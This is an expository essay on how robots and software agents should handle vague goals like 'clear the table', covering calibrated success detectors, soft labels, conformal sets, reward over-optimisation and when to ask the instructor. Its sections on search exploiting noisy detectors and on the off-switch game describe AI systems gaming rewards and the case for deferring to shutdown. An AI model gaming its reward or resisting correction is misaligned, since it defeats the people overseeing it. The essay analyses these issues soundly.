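A strict boundary gives a table with 4 crumbs the same score as a table with 100. A calibrated score matches the share of judges who would call each table clear, so the two tables get different scores. The designer only has to predict what people will say about each table, so she doesn't have to decide where "clear" stops applying.

### What a score of 0.5 could be right about

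A rain forecast is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days with a forecast of 70 per cent. Vote shares can be calibrated in the same way when the question has a correct answer. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the example of multiple-choice questions on which 60 per cent of respondents pick the first option. The vote shares are calibrated if the first option is correct for 60 per cent of those questions.

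Nobody has correct labels for whether tables with 12 crumbs are clear. On most theories of vagueness, no such labels exist. Epistemicists believe there is a hidden cutoff, but it would make either all of these tables clear or none of them, so the share of clear ones would never be 0.5.

Even when an instruction is vague, there is a fact about what share of people would say it was carried out. A score of 0.5 is right in this sense if a judge picked at random has an even chance of calling the table clear. Engineers often test something else with the usual measure, expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct predictions, where "correct" usually means matching the majority vote.

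*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that measuring calibration against the majority label can penalise a classifier for matching human judgement. Suppose six judges in ten call each table in a set clear. The majority label is always "clear", so a classifier that scores every table 0.6 is right 100 per cent of the time with 60 per cent confidence, an apparent error of 0.4. A classifier that scores every table 1 has no error. Baan and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences where a hundred people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the human vote shares exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a real language model.

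They propose comparing the score with the vote share on each item separately. With two possible answers, the error is the difference between the score and the share. Temperature scaling, a standard repair that divides a model's raw values by a constant, as RoboJev does, cut the ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but it reduced the average distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22.

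In *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, Leznik (2026) suggests a smaller and sensible change, which is to keep the groups but replace the fraction of positive labels in each with the average vote share. He also argues that the ordinary measure favours overconfident models even when each label is one randomly drawn vote, but this seems mistaken. If 510 of a thousand random votes are "clear", a score of 0.51 has no error, because the measure averages the votes before comparing them with the score. So a designer who can collect only one vote per table can still check calibration on average, provided she has plenty of tables and doesn't replace the votes with majorities.

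### Training on votes and training on majorities

As noted earlier, mixed labels push a classifier's score towards the label share. To see why, suppose a share q of judges call a table clear. The average cross-entropy penalty for a score p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The slope of the average penalty is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. If 60 per cent of judges call a table clear, the average penalty is 0.67 for a score of 0.6 and 0.98 for a score of 0.9. A flexible enough network trained on enough votes will therefore converge to 0.6.

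If the designer replaces the votes with their majority before training, the network learns the probability that a majority will say "clear". *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) derives this for a simple model in which several people label each example independently. The figures below come from applying the same reasoning to the table that 60 per cent of judges call clear.

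| Judges per table | Score learned from all votes | Score learned from majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Adding labellers makes a classifier trained on majority labels more overconfident. But Cheng and colleagues find that when the classifier's assumptions about the labellers are wrong, majority labels still locate the boundary more accurately as labellers are added, while training on all the votes stops benefiting from extra labellers. A designer who only wants a cutoff may reasonably use majority labels, but one who wants scores for borderline tables should keep all the votes.

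An engineer can train the classifier on each labeller's vote separately or on the share of labellers who voted for success, called a soft label. With full sets of votes, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found no significant difference between the two methods. A version of the calibration error was 0.019 for both, compared with 0.082 for majority labels. With only a few labellers per item, single votes did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons.

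A share estimated from a few people is imprecise. If the true share is 0.5, the standard error is 0.22 with five votes and 0.05 with a hundred. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) finds that a few labellers are enough to make a model's scores resemble human vote shares overall, but that ranking items by how much people disagree takes many more. Label smoothing, a simpler alternative that lowers every success label from 1 to, say, 0.9, can help with the overall resemblance but not with the ranking, because it would give the spotless table and the 10-crumb table the same target.

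Some robot detectors are trained without examples that divided their labellers. For about a fifth of RoboJev's training records, Chen used labels from other AI models. He averaged their probabilities, which could have produced soft labels of 0.5, but kept only the videos where the average was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. General-purpose language models may have a similar gap in their training. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that this training, especially on problems with checkable answers, optimises them to predict the majority label.

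### How much soft labels help

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers asked 2,571 people to sort tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck, and collected about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 pictures. They then trained eight kinds of neural network twice, once on the usual single labels and once on the share of votes each category received. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on other pictures from the same collection, and from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on less similar pictures, such as zebras that the network should classify as horses. The networks trained on vote shares were also much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

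It isn't clear that the softness of the labels caused the gain in accuracy. Collecting labels from fifty people also corrects mistakes in the original labels, and *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that earlier studies didn't separate the two effects. It does confirm that networks trained on human soft labels are uncertain about more of the items that people are uncertain about.

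The photographs are also a poor model for the crumb example. Peterson and colleagues chose 32-by-32-pixel images partly because the low resolution made people disagree. A sharper photograph would usually show whether the animal was a cat or a dog, so most of this disagreement is more like uncertainty about the hidden corner of the table than disagreement about the 12 crumbs in plain view.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used the same photographs and sentence pairs, plus a dataset that includes ratings of politeness, a concept about as vague as "clear". Soft labels brought the predictions an average of 32 per cent closer to the human vote shares than majority labels did, by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, and accuracy was the same or better on every dataset. The researchers argue that when people legitimately disagree,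 the vote share is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of something else. This is persuasive for politeness, but the correct answer for a blurred photograph of a cat is "cat", however many people say "dog".

### Everyone torn, or two camps

A label share of 0.5 can mean that the judges are split into two camps, each certain of its answer, or that every judge is torn and picks at random. The designer can tell which is true by showing the same people another table with 12 crumbs.

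| | Everyone torn | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "clear" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that one person gives the same answer twice | 50% | 100% |
| Best prediction for a known instructor | 0.5 | 1 or 0 |

If judges split evenly into two camps, one answering yes and the other no, a score of 0.5 is calibrated for the population but wrong for each person. A robot that works for one household should learn which camp its instructor is in. Baan and colleagues assume that all the judges of an item draw their answers from the same distribution, which describes a group where each judge is torn between yes and no. Under their measure, a score of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated whether the judges were torn or split into camps.

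Asking people how sure they are is another way to separate the cases. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) builds soft labels from each labeller's stated confidence, adjusted for how often that person agrees with others. Torn judges would then give numbers near 0.5, while the two camps would give ones and zeros. Both groups average 0.5, so the designer needs to keep the individual numbers as well as the average.

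Asking people how confident they are also helps when those who are unsure tend to choose the same answer. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) describes astronomers sorting galaxies into two types. Most of them seem to have chosen the same type in doubtful cases, which made them look more certain than they were. The paper suggests weighting each vote by the voter's confidence.

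A designer could also use a range of scores instead of a single number. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) trains a model on a set of acceptable label distributions, with one output for the pessimistic end and another for the optimistic end. Among the mostly torn labellers from earlier, 20 per cent accept only "clear" and 60 per cent accept both answers, so the share who say "clear" could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. With two camps of equal size, each accepting only one answer, the share must be 0.5. The method's mathematical guarantee requires the true distribution to lie inside the set, but the distribution may fall outside it if the designer builds the set from only a few votes.

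### A detector that outputs a set

Conformal prediction also replaces the single answer with a set, in this case a set of labels. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the right label, say at least 90 per cent of the time, and uses a batch of labelled examples to decide which labels to include.

Suppose the designer has 99 labelled tables. Of these, 59 are obvious successes or failures, and the classifier gives their correct labels a score of 1. The other 40 have 10 crumbs each. Six in ten judges would call such a table clear, and the classifier gives "success" 0.6 and "failure" 0.4. The designer labels each table with the vote of one randomly chosen judge, so about 16 of the 40 get the label "failure".

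1. For each of the 99 tables, she writes down the score the classifier gave to the label the table actually received. This gives 59 scores of 1, about 24 of 0.6 and about 16 of 0.4.
2. She takes the tenth lowest score as her threshold, because she is willing to miss one label in ten and 10 per cent of 99 + 1 is 10. The threshold is 0.4.
3. For a new table, she includes every label that scores at least 0.4.

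A new table with 10 crumbs scores 0.6 for success and 0.4 for failure, so the output is {success, failure}. For a spotless table, the output is {success}.

If she had used majority labels, all 40 borderline tables would have been labelled successes with a score of 0.6, and the threshold would have been 0.6. The output for a table with 10 crumbs would be {success}, which omits the label chosen by four in ten judges. Across all tables, the sets would miss about 16 per cent of individual votes, although she had asked for at most 10 per cent.

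Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found this in medical data. Dermatologists listed the plausible conditions for photographs of skin and often disagreed. The researchers set the threshold using the top-voted condition, aiming for sets that included the right label 72 per cent of the time. The sets fell short of that target by about 10 percentage points on average when checked against the experts' own annotations. The researchers closed the gap by drawing labels at random in proportion to the experts' opinions, as in the example.

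Drawing several labels per photograph makes the result depend less on luck, but weakens the guarantee. A designer who accepts missing 10 per cent of labels can then prove only that she will miss at most 20 per cent, though the miss rate in the experiments stayed close to 10 per cent. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a variant that restores the full guarantee.

The guarantee covers all tables together, which is a weakness when goals are vague. If only a tenth of the tables were borderline, the designer could output {success} for every table with 10 crumbs and miss only 4 per cent of votes overall. She would meet her 90 per cent target without ever reporting that a table was borderline. The set {success, failure} also doesn't explain the doubt, since a hidden corner can produce the same set.

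### Good ranking without calibration

Current detectors are better at ranking attempts than at accurately estimating each attempt's probability of success. The usual measure of ranking is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) give an ordinary vision-language model, with no extra training, a video and a statement that the robot in it completes the task. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". To detect success, they combine how much the probability of "True" relative to "False" rises during the video with the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the end. On 279 attempts, 150 of them successes, the larger of two open models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.965 and the smaller one 0.939,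 compared with 0.930 for a detector trained specifically on robot data.

The combined number is a sum of differences between logarithms, so it can be negative or greater than 1 and isn't a probability. The designer can use it to rank attempts, but not to estimate what share of the judges would accept a given attempt.

RoboJev does output a probability, and it shows how differently ranking and calibration can hold up on new robots.

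| | Attempts | ROC-AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot of the type it was trained on | 268 | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 0.890 | 0.148 |

On unseen robots, the ranking was still useful, but the calibration error was more than four times as large, and the scores were often lower than the actual success rate. Chen advises labeling some local examples before choosing a threshold.

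A detector can rank attempts well and still be poorly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.5 into 0.25, which leaves ROC-AUC unchanged but makes calibrated scores too low. A detector that gave every success 0.52 and every failure 0.51 would rank them perfectly despite being poorly calibrated. A detector that gave each of the 279 attempts a score of 0.54, the overall success rate, would be calibrated but have a ROC-AUC of 0.5. *CalVLA* (2026) also distinguishes ranking from calibration when it measures whether a robot's confidence separates failures from successes.

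A designer can often turn a good ranking into probabilities by fitting a curve to labelled examples. *VLAConf* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, to convert a signal from a robot's video into the probability that the attempt will succeed. But the curve can only match those labels. The RoboJev figures come from attempts recorded as successes or failures, and Chen left the 65 unclear community videos out of his accuracy figures. A low calibration error on such data doesn't show that a table with 12 crumbs will score 0.5.

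### Why a calibrated reward pushes past the middle

If the scores do match label shares, they make a better reward than the evenly graded one. Label shares usually follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, so removing a crumb raises the reward most where people are most divided. On the earlier curve, with its boundary at 11.5 crumbs and a steepness of 0.5, about 44 per cent of judges accept a table with 12 crumbs, and 85 per cent accept one with 8.

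Suppose again that the last 12 crumbs are stuck in jam and removing each one carries a penalty of 0.06. With the evenly graded reward, the robot left all 12 on the table. With the S-shaped reward, going from 12 crumbs to 8 adds 0.41 to the score and 0.24 to the penalty, so the robot keeps cleaning. It stops at 8 because removing one more crumb would add only 0.05 to the score, less than the 0.06 penalty. More generally, if every crumb carries the same penalty, the robot does best either not to start or to clean the table at least until half the judges would accept it.

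### Scores for states nobody has seen

A different kind of uncertainty can also produce a score of 0.5. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) builds on VICE, the method that keeps retraining a classifier with the robot's own states as failures, to help robots explore. VICE's classifier often learned a sharp boundary and scored every state on the way to the goal near zero, so the scores didn't help the robot choose which states to try.

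MURAL scores a state by training on it twice. It adds the state to the data as a success, trains the classifier, and notes the probability that the classifier now gives to success. It then does the same with the state labelled as a failure. The score is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. A state unlike anything in the data is easy to fit either way, so it scores about 0.5. (To save time, the researchers first train a network that can approximate each retraining in a single step.)

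If the classifier treats every state separately, the score has an exact formula. For a state that the robot has visited N times and that appears G times among the examples of success, it is

(G + 1) / (N + G + 2).

A state that isn't among the examples therefore scores 1/(N + 2) after N visits, which is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after eight and 0.01 after 98. The robot gets a reward for reaching a new state, and that reward shrinks each time it returns. With a real network, states that resemble the successes keep higher scores, which guides the search. In simulated mazes and robot tasks, MURAL learned faster than VICE and often reached better results.

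These scores can help a robot explore and learn, but they don't predict human judgement. A table lying on its side scores 0.5 on the first visit, though every judge would call it a failure. As with VICE, the score of a table with 12 crumbs falls with every visit, even if half of the judges would accept it. A designer therefore needs a separate score to decide whether the job is finished.

### How searching undoes calibration

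Suppose the designer's detector predicts label shares with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot can leave the table in any of 1,000 arrangements, each with 12 crumbs and a true label share of 0.5. The arrangements differ only in where the crumbs lie and how the light falls. The robot picks the one with the highest score.

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking table therefore scores about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.1 = 0.82, though half of the judges would reject it.

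| Arrangements the robot compares | Average score of the best-looking one | True label share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Ordinary noise in the detector is enough to cause this, without any tipping or hiding of crumbs. The detector might even have passed a calibration test. In ordinary photographs, most tables that score 0.82 are cleaner than average, so about 82 per cent of judges may accept them, but a score of 0.82 among the robot's 1,000 tables can only be luck. A detector is calibrated for a particular collection of tables, and a robot that searches for high scores creates a different collection.

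Searching can still help when the candidates really differ. Suppose the true label shares also vary around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best-looking of 1,000 tables then scores about 0.86 and has a true share of about 0.57. The robot has found a slightly better table, but four-fifths of the apparent improvement is noise.

A conformal set also loses its guarantee when the robot selects the best-looking table. That table scores 0.82 for success and 0.18 for failure, so the earlier threshold of 0.4 gives {success}, although an unselected table with 12 crumbs would usually have given {success, failure}. The guarantee assumes that new and labelled tables are as alike as if they had been shuffled together, and the robot's choice breaks this assumption.

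A flawed score can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in choosing from a list, because the robot can learn to do whatever raises the score. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest robot experiment, in which a robot arm was told to put the fruit in the bowl. At first the arm succeeded 10 per cent of the time and kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana. TOPReward gave high scores to both objects, and after training with it as the reward, the arm succeeded only 5 per cent of the time. With the paper's own method, the success rate rose to 100 per cent in about 90 minutes.

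This is evidence that a score can rank well on one set of videos and fail as a reward elsewhere. It is weaker evidence for the selection effect, since TOPReward seems to have misjudged the ice cream cone from the start. Memmel and colleagues were also testing a rival method, mainly with the smaller kind of model. A cone in the bowl is a clear failure, so the experiment doesn't involve vagueness.

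In their method, a model describes the video without being given the instruction, which keeps the description from presuming success. A second step writes out what success would look like and scores the description against that. For "clear the table", this step would have to set how many crumbs are allowed, so it could impose a cutoff that the instructor never chose.

### Retraining on the states the robot reaches

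The natural remedy is to show people the tables the robot leaves, much as Singh, Yang and colleagues did in 2019. If 50 judges vote on the table that scored 0.82, about half will reject it, and the designer can add their votes to the training data. She then retrains the detector, lets the robot search again, and repeats the process.

Each round of retraining corrects the errors the robot has found, but the robot then searches among the ones that remain. If retraining halves the noise, the best-looking of 1,000 tables still scores 0.66. Bringing that score below 0.6 would require reducing the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is less than the sampling error in a vote of 50 people. The designer must also keep paying for votes as long as the robot keeps learning.

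VICE and MURAL avoid this problem by treating every state the robot reaches as a failure, but their scores then no longer predict votes. Li and colleagues train MURAL's classifier on equal numbers of success examples and robot states. Suppose the success examples all show spotless tables, and the robot has learned to leave only spotless tables. In MURAL's formula, G then equals N, so a spotless table scores 0.5, although every judge would call it clear. The score may still have guided the robot to that state, but people can no longer use it to tell that the robot has succeeded.

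An easier precaution is to keep a second detector that isn't used to choose the table. If its errors are independent of the first one's, its score for the best-looking table will average 0.5, and the difference between 0.82 and 0.5 is how much of the first score was luck. This works only while the robot doesn't train against the second detector, and only for errors the two don't share. If both overrate tables in bright light, a robot that has learned to open the curtains will get a high score from each.

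## Asking the instructor

A calibrated score predicts how a randomly chosen judge would vote, but a household robot works for one person, who is often in the next room. The robot can show her the table and ask whether it is clean enough. Suppose it has removed all but 12 crumbs, which are stuck in jam.

### What a question is worth

Removing each of the last 12 crumbs carries a penalty of 0.06. The robot has already removed the other 88, so the effort spent on them doesn't affect its choice. Suppose the instructor has one of the ten admissible cutoffs in mind, and the robot assigns each the same probability. A table that meets her cutoff is worth 1, and any other table is worth 0.

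If the robot doesn't ask, its best option is to stop, which is worth 0.50 because half of the cutoffs allow 12 crumbs. Cleaning down to 10 is worth 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48, and cleaning down to 2 is worth 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

Suppose the robot asks, "Is this clear enough?" Half the time she says yes, and the robot stops and gets the full 1. If she says no, her cutoff is somewhere from 2 to 10, and the robot does best to clean down to 2, which is worth 0.40. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70, so asking adds 0.20.

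The robot learns more by asking how many crumbs it can leave. If the instructor's cutoff is 12 or more, it stops. Otherwise it cleans down to her cutoff, which is worth 0.88 if the cutoff is 10, 0.76 if it is 8, and so on down to 0.40 if it is 2. The average across all cutoffs is 0.82, so this question adds 0.32.

The robot should ask a question only if the benefits of asking outweigh the drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for software agents on long tasks. It lists three drawbacks: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits for an answer, and the loss of trust if the agent asks too often. It leaves combining these drawbacks and the benefits in one calculation to future work.

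The gain also depends on how hard the remaining crumbs are to remove.

| Penalty for each remaining crumb | Value without asking | With a yes-or-no question | With a question about the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.985 |
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what the robot does. When the crumbs are loose, the robot may as well clean down to 2 without asking. When removing each crumb carries a penalty of 0.20, a yes-or-no question adds nothing, because the robot would stop even if the instructor said no.

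The robot could also repeat the yes-or-no question after every two crumbs. With the penalty at 0.06, it would then stop exactly at her cutoff and score 0.82, after an average of 2.4 questions. If each question subtracted 0.05 from the score, the result would be 0.70, compared with 0.77 for asking about the cutoff once.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used similar reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* to argue that a robot can have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can act, which has an expected value of E[U], switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If she allows the action exactly when U is positive, the third option has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. That is never less than the better of the other two, and it is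 more if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

In the table example, the action is stopping at 12 crumbs rather than cleaning down to 2. U is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 if she would accept 12 crumbs, and 0 − 0.40 = −0.40 if she wouldn't. The expected value of acting without her is 0.10, and that of letting her decide is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. The difference is 0.20, the same amount the yes-or-no question added.

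The argument for deference holds only if the robot is uncertain and the person chooses well. A robot that is sure 12 crumbs are fine expects to gain nothing by asking. If the person's answer is right with probability a, whatever her cutoff is, the expected gain from asking is (a − 0.6)/2, or zero if a is 0.6 or less. For example, the gain is 0.10 if she is right 80 per cent of the time. The simple version of the game also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the robot cannot influence her decision.

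All of this assumes that U has a definite value before she answers, which is doubtful for a borderline table.

### What an answer does under each theory

According to epistemicists, not even the instructor can know the true cutoff for "clear". If she is no better than chance at judging whether 12 crumbs are within the cutoff, a is 0.5 and her answer gives the robot no information. She might do slightly better than chance, since the cutoff depends partly on how people like her use the word, but there is no reason to expect her to be right more than 60 per cent of the time. An epistemicist should therefore have the robot ask whether the table is good enough for her, which she can usually tell even though she may not know whether it is clear.

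On a degree theory, the table is clear to degree 0.5, and a yes or no from the instructor reveals nothing more about how clear it is. But asking about her plans can still be useful, because the robot may not know how much a half-clear table is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 0.9 if she wants to put down a laptop and 0.1 if she is about to roll out pastry, and the two are equally likely. Stopping is worth 0.50 on average. If the robot asks what the table is for, it can stop for the laptop and clean down to 2 for the pastry, which averages 0.65.

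For a supervaluationist, "the table is clear" is neither true nor false, so the instructor has no fact to report. Her answer rules out some of the admissible cutoffs. Without probabilities over the cutoffs, we can't calculate an average of 0.70, but we can still compare the options for each answer she might give.

| | She would accept 12 crumbs | She would reject 12 crumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop without asking | 1 | 0 |
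| Clean down to 2 without asking | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ask first | 1 | 0.40 |

If asking has no downside and the instructor's ruling settles the matter, asking is at least as good as either alternative, whatever she answers. If asking has a small downside, stopping without asking is slightly better when she would have said yes, but that downside is the most the robot can lose by asking. The robot could instead settle the matter itself by an arbitrary choice, as in mind-making, but that choice wouldn't depend on anything she cares about.

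On the indecision view, the instructor may not have decided what to count as clear until the robot asks, so her answer creates the standard. MacFarlane warns against confusing the chance that someone will put a threshold in a certain place with the chance that it is already there. In his example, Mary has to choose between farming and the arts. She would prefer the country if she farmed and the city if she chose the arts. If she is 80 per cent likely to choose the arts, it doesn't follow that there is an 80 per cent chance that she prefers the city now. Similarly, the robot can't treat 0.50 as the chance that the table is clear, but the calculation still works with 0.50 as the chance that the instructor will accept the table if asked.

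The indecision view also affects what the robot should tell the instructor. MacFarlane points out that if someone has resolved to pick only tall people for a team, deciding who counts as tall is partly deciding what kind of team to have. The instructor, too, is deciding what kind of table she wants and what she is willing to give up for it, so the robot should mention that the crumbs are stuck in jam and that removing them will take ten minutes. She needs that information to choose a cutoff, though it has no bearing on where a hidden one would lie. If she says she doesn't mind, that answer is as useful as a yes.

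Under every theory, she also has some authority to decide, because it is her table and her instruction. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats permission as a separate reason to ask, which can apply even when the agent knows every fact. For example, an agent asked to clean up generated files can reasonably put a thumbnail in the trash, because the user has 30 days to get it back, but it may need approval to delete the file permanently. Her authority has limits, though. If she shares the kitchen, someone else may have a say, and in a restaurant a hygiene rule may override her decision.

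### Which states to ask about

The robot experiments on asking the instructor mostly deal with problems other than vagueness. In 2019, Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf, using only camera images. They gave it 80 pictures of success for each task. At fixed intervals during training, the robot showed a person the state its classifier had scored highest since the last question, and the person labelled it a success or a failure. Training took 90 minutes to 4 hours.

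| Task | Questions asked | Fixed classifier | Questions only | VICE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates over ten trials, and the question counts apply to the methods that ask questions. As before, VICE treats the robot's own states as failures. In simulation, the results of VICE alone and of questions alone varied a lot between training runs, so their columns are less certain than the last one. Still, a few dozen answers combined with VICE turned complete failure into success on all three tasks.

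Singh and colleagues also tried a standard approach, asking about the states where the classifier was most uncertain, and found that it didn't work very well. They wanted to catch failures that the classifier had mistaken for successes, and those have high scores. Asking about high-scoring states is a good defence against a robot that tips the table over. But the robot would ask about a table scoring 0.5 only if nothing since the last question had scored higher. A designer worried about both exploitation and borderline states therefore needs the robot to ask about middling scores as well as high ones.

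*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method in which the robot asks a person about doubtful cases instead. A language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one step remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, if someone tells it to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it can ask which. KnowNo assumes that even a vague instruction, such as to move "a few" blocks, has a definite goal behind it.

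A robot may also ask about the wrong feature. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* retells a fable about a neural network trained to recognise tanks. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine. If it asked about cases near its boundary, it might show the user meaningless images of medium brightness. The user would label them "not tanks", and the network would learn that only very bright pictures count as tanks. It needed to ask instead which concept the user meant.

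The crumb classifier could make the same mistake if its spotless tables again mostly appeared in daylight. Questions about tables at dusk would then waste time. The robot should ask about a spotless table under a lamp or a filthy one in sunlight, since one answer would distinguish cleanliness from daylight. Arbital suggests finding such cases by preventing the system from relearning its first concept and checking whether it can learn a substantially different one.

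A commenter on the page objected that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a human would say about the two concepts, so the difficulty is motivation. The reply was that a system can't rely on this while it is still learning what a user is or wants. For a modern vision-language model, the commenter is probably right about tanks and lamplight. But the model can know that "clear" is about crumbs and still not know how many crumbs this instructor will accept.

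Some recent success detectors can report uncertainty. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, instructed one to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and used it to decide when a robot should stop carrying out one command and get the next from its planner. Compared with a fixed timer, the detector raised success in simulation from 52 to 57 per cent on long tasks and from 73 to 81 per cent on tasks with indirect instructions. But after an "uncertain" answer, their control loop can only continue the command or return to the planner, and neither involves asking a person.

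Hu and colleagues also added random errors to the detector's answers. Frequent false reports of success did much more damage than frequent false reports of failure, which suggests that a robot should treat "uncertain" as "no". The errors were independent from one moment to the next, though, so a wrong "no" was usually corrected soon. But a table with 12 crumbs could produce the same "uncertain" at every check, and the robot might keep scrubbing until it ran out of time.

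### Whether language-model agents ask

There is more evidence about software agents, and much of it shows them asking too little. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured necessary details in programming and database tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. When given all the details, models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent.

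In one of the database tasks, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told the cutoff for "quick". The word is vague, but Trinh and colleagues require every gap to have a single correct answer, so the simulated person can give an exact number of seconds. That makes the test easy to mark, and it matches the first calculation, in which the instructor had a cutoff in mind. The task doesn't test how an agent should deal with someone who has never thought about a cutoff.

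Some training methods also assume that the goal exists before the question is asked. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) values a question by how far the answer moves the model's beliefs towards a "ground-truth goal". Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question by how much the answer raises the probability of the known correct result. The assumption fails if the instructor forms her standard only when asked. A designer could use whatever standard the instructor announces as the goal, but then even a careless or pressured answer would count as informative.

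Vague wording may also make agents less likely to ask. Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail from a task with replacing it with a loose phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". The loose phrases often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, found a related difference in 20,160 runs of software agents. To estimate the benefit of asking, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked for clarification with the same system's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 6.6 when the stated goal had several reasonable readings. Neither study separated vagueness from ambiguity, so the evidence for borderline cases is indirect.

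How often an agent asks the instructor depends heavily on its harness, the software that manages the model's context and tools. Huang and colleagues tested five models with each of four harnesses. With one harness, agents asked in 26.6 per cent of runs with unclear instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three.

Agents also ask less often in practice than their stated judgements suggest. Pochampally gave ten models short scenarios and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally then gave them some of the same tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often when acting, and one model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tool setting never mentioned permission.

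These failures seem fixable. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to act and when to ask, they made the right choice in at least 97 per cent of cases. So a designer who wants a robot to ask about tables with 3 to 20 crumbs should write that down rather than leave it to the model's judgement. Training can help too. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions in one test, and correctly judged whether to ask in 84 per cent of all cases. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that prompting alone wasn't enough, because models either asked about everything or asked questions that didn't recover the missing information.

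### Fatigue, and verdicts as precedents

A robot that asks about every borderline table would soon become a nuisance. Trinh and colleagues penalise irrelevant questions in their scoring. An agent that uncovers four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5 per cent, because 8 per cent of its questions are relevant.

People who get many requests may also stop reading them. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* reposts figures from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent as they gained experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed strategy and step in when something goes wrong, so the rise isn't necessarily due to fatigue.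 But if a tired instructor's answers were right only 70 per cent of the time, a yes-or-no question at 12 crumbs would add 0.05 instead of 0.20.

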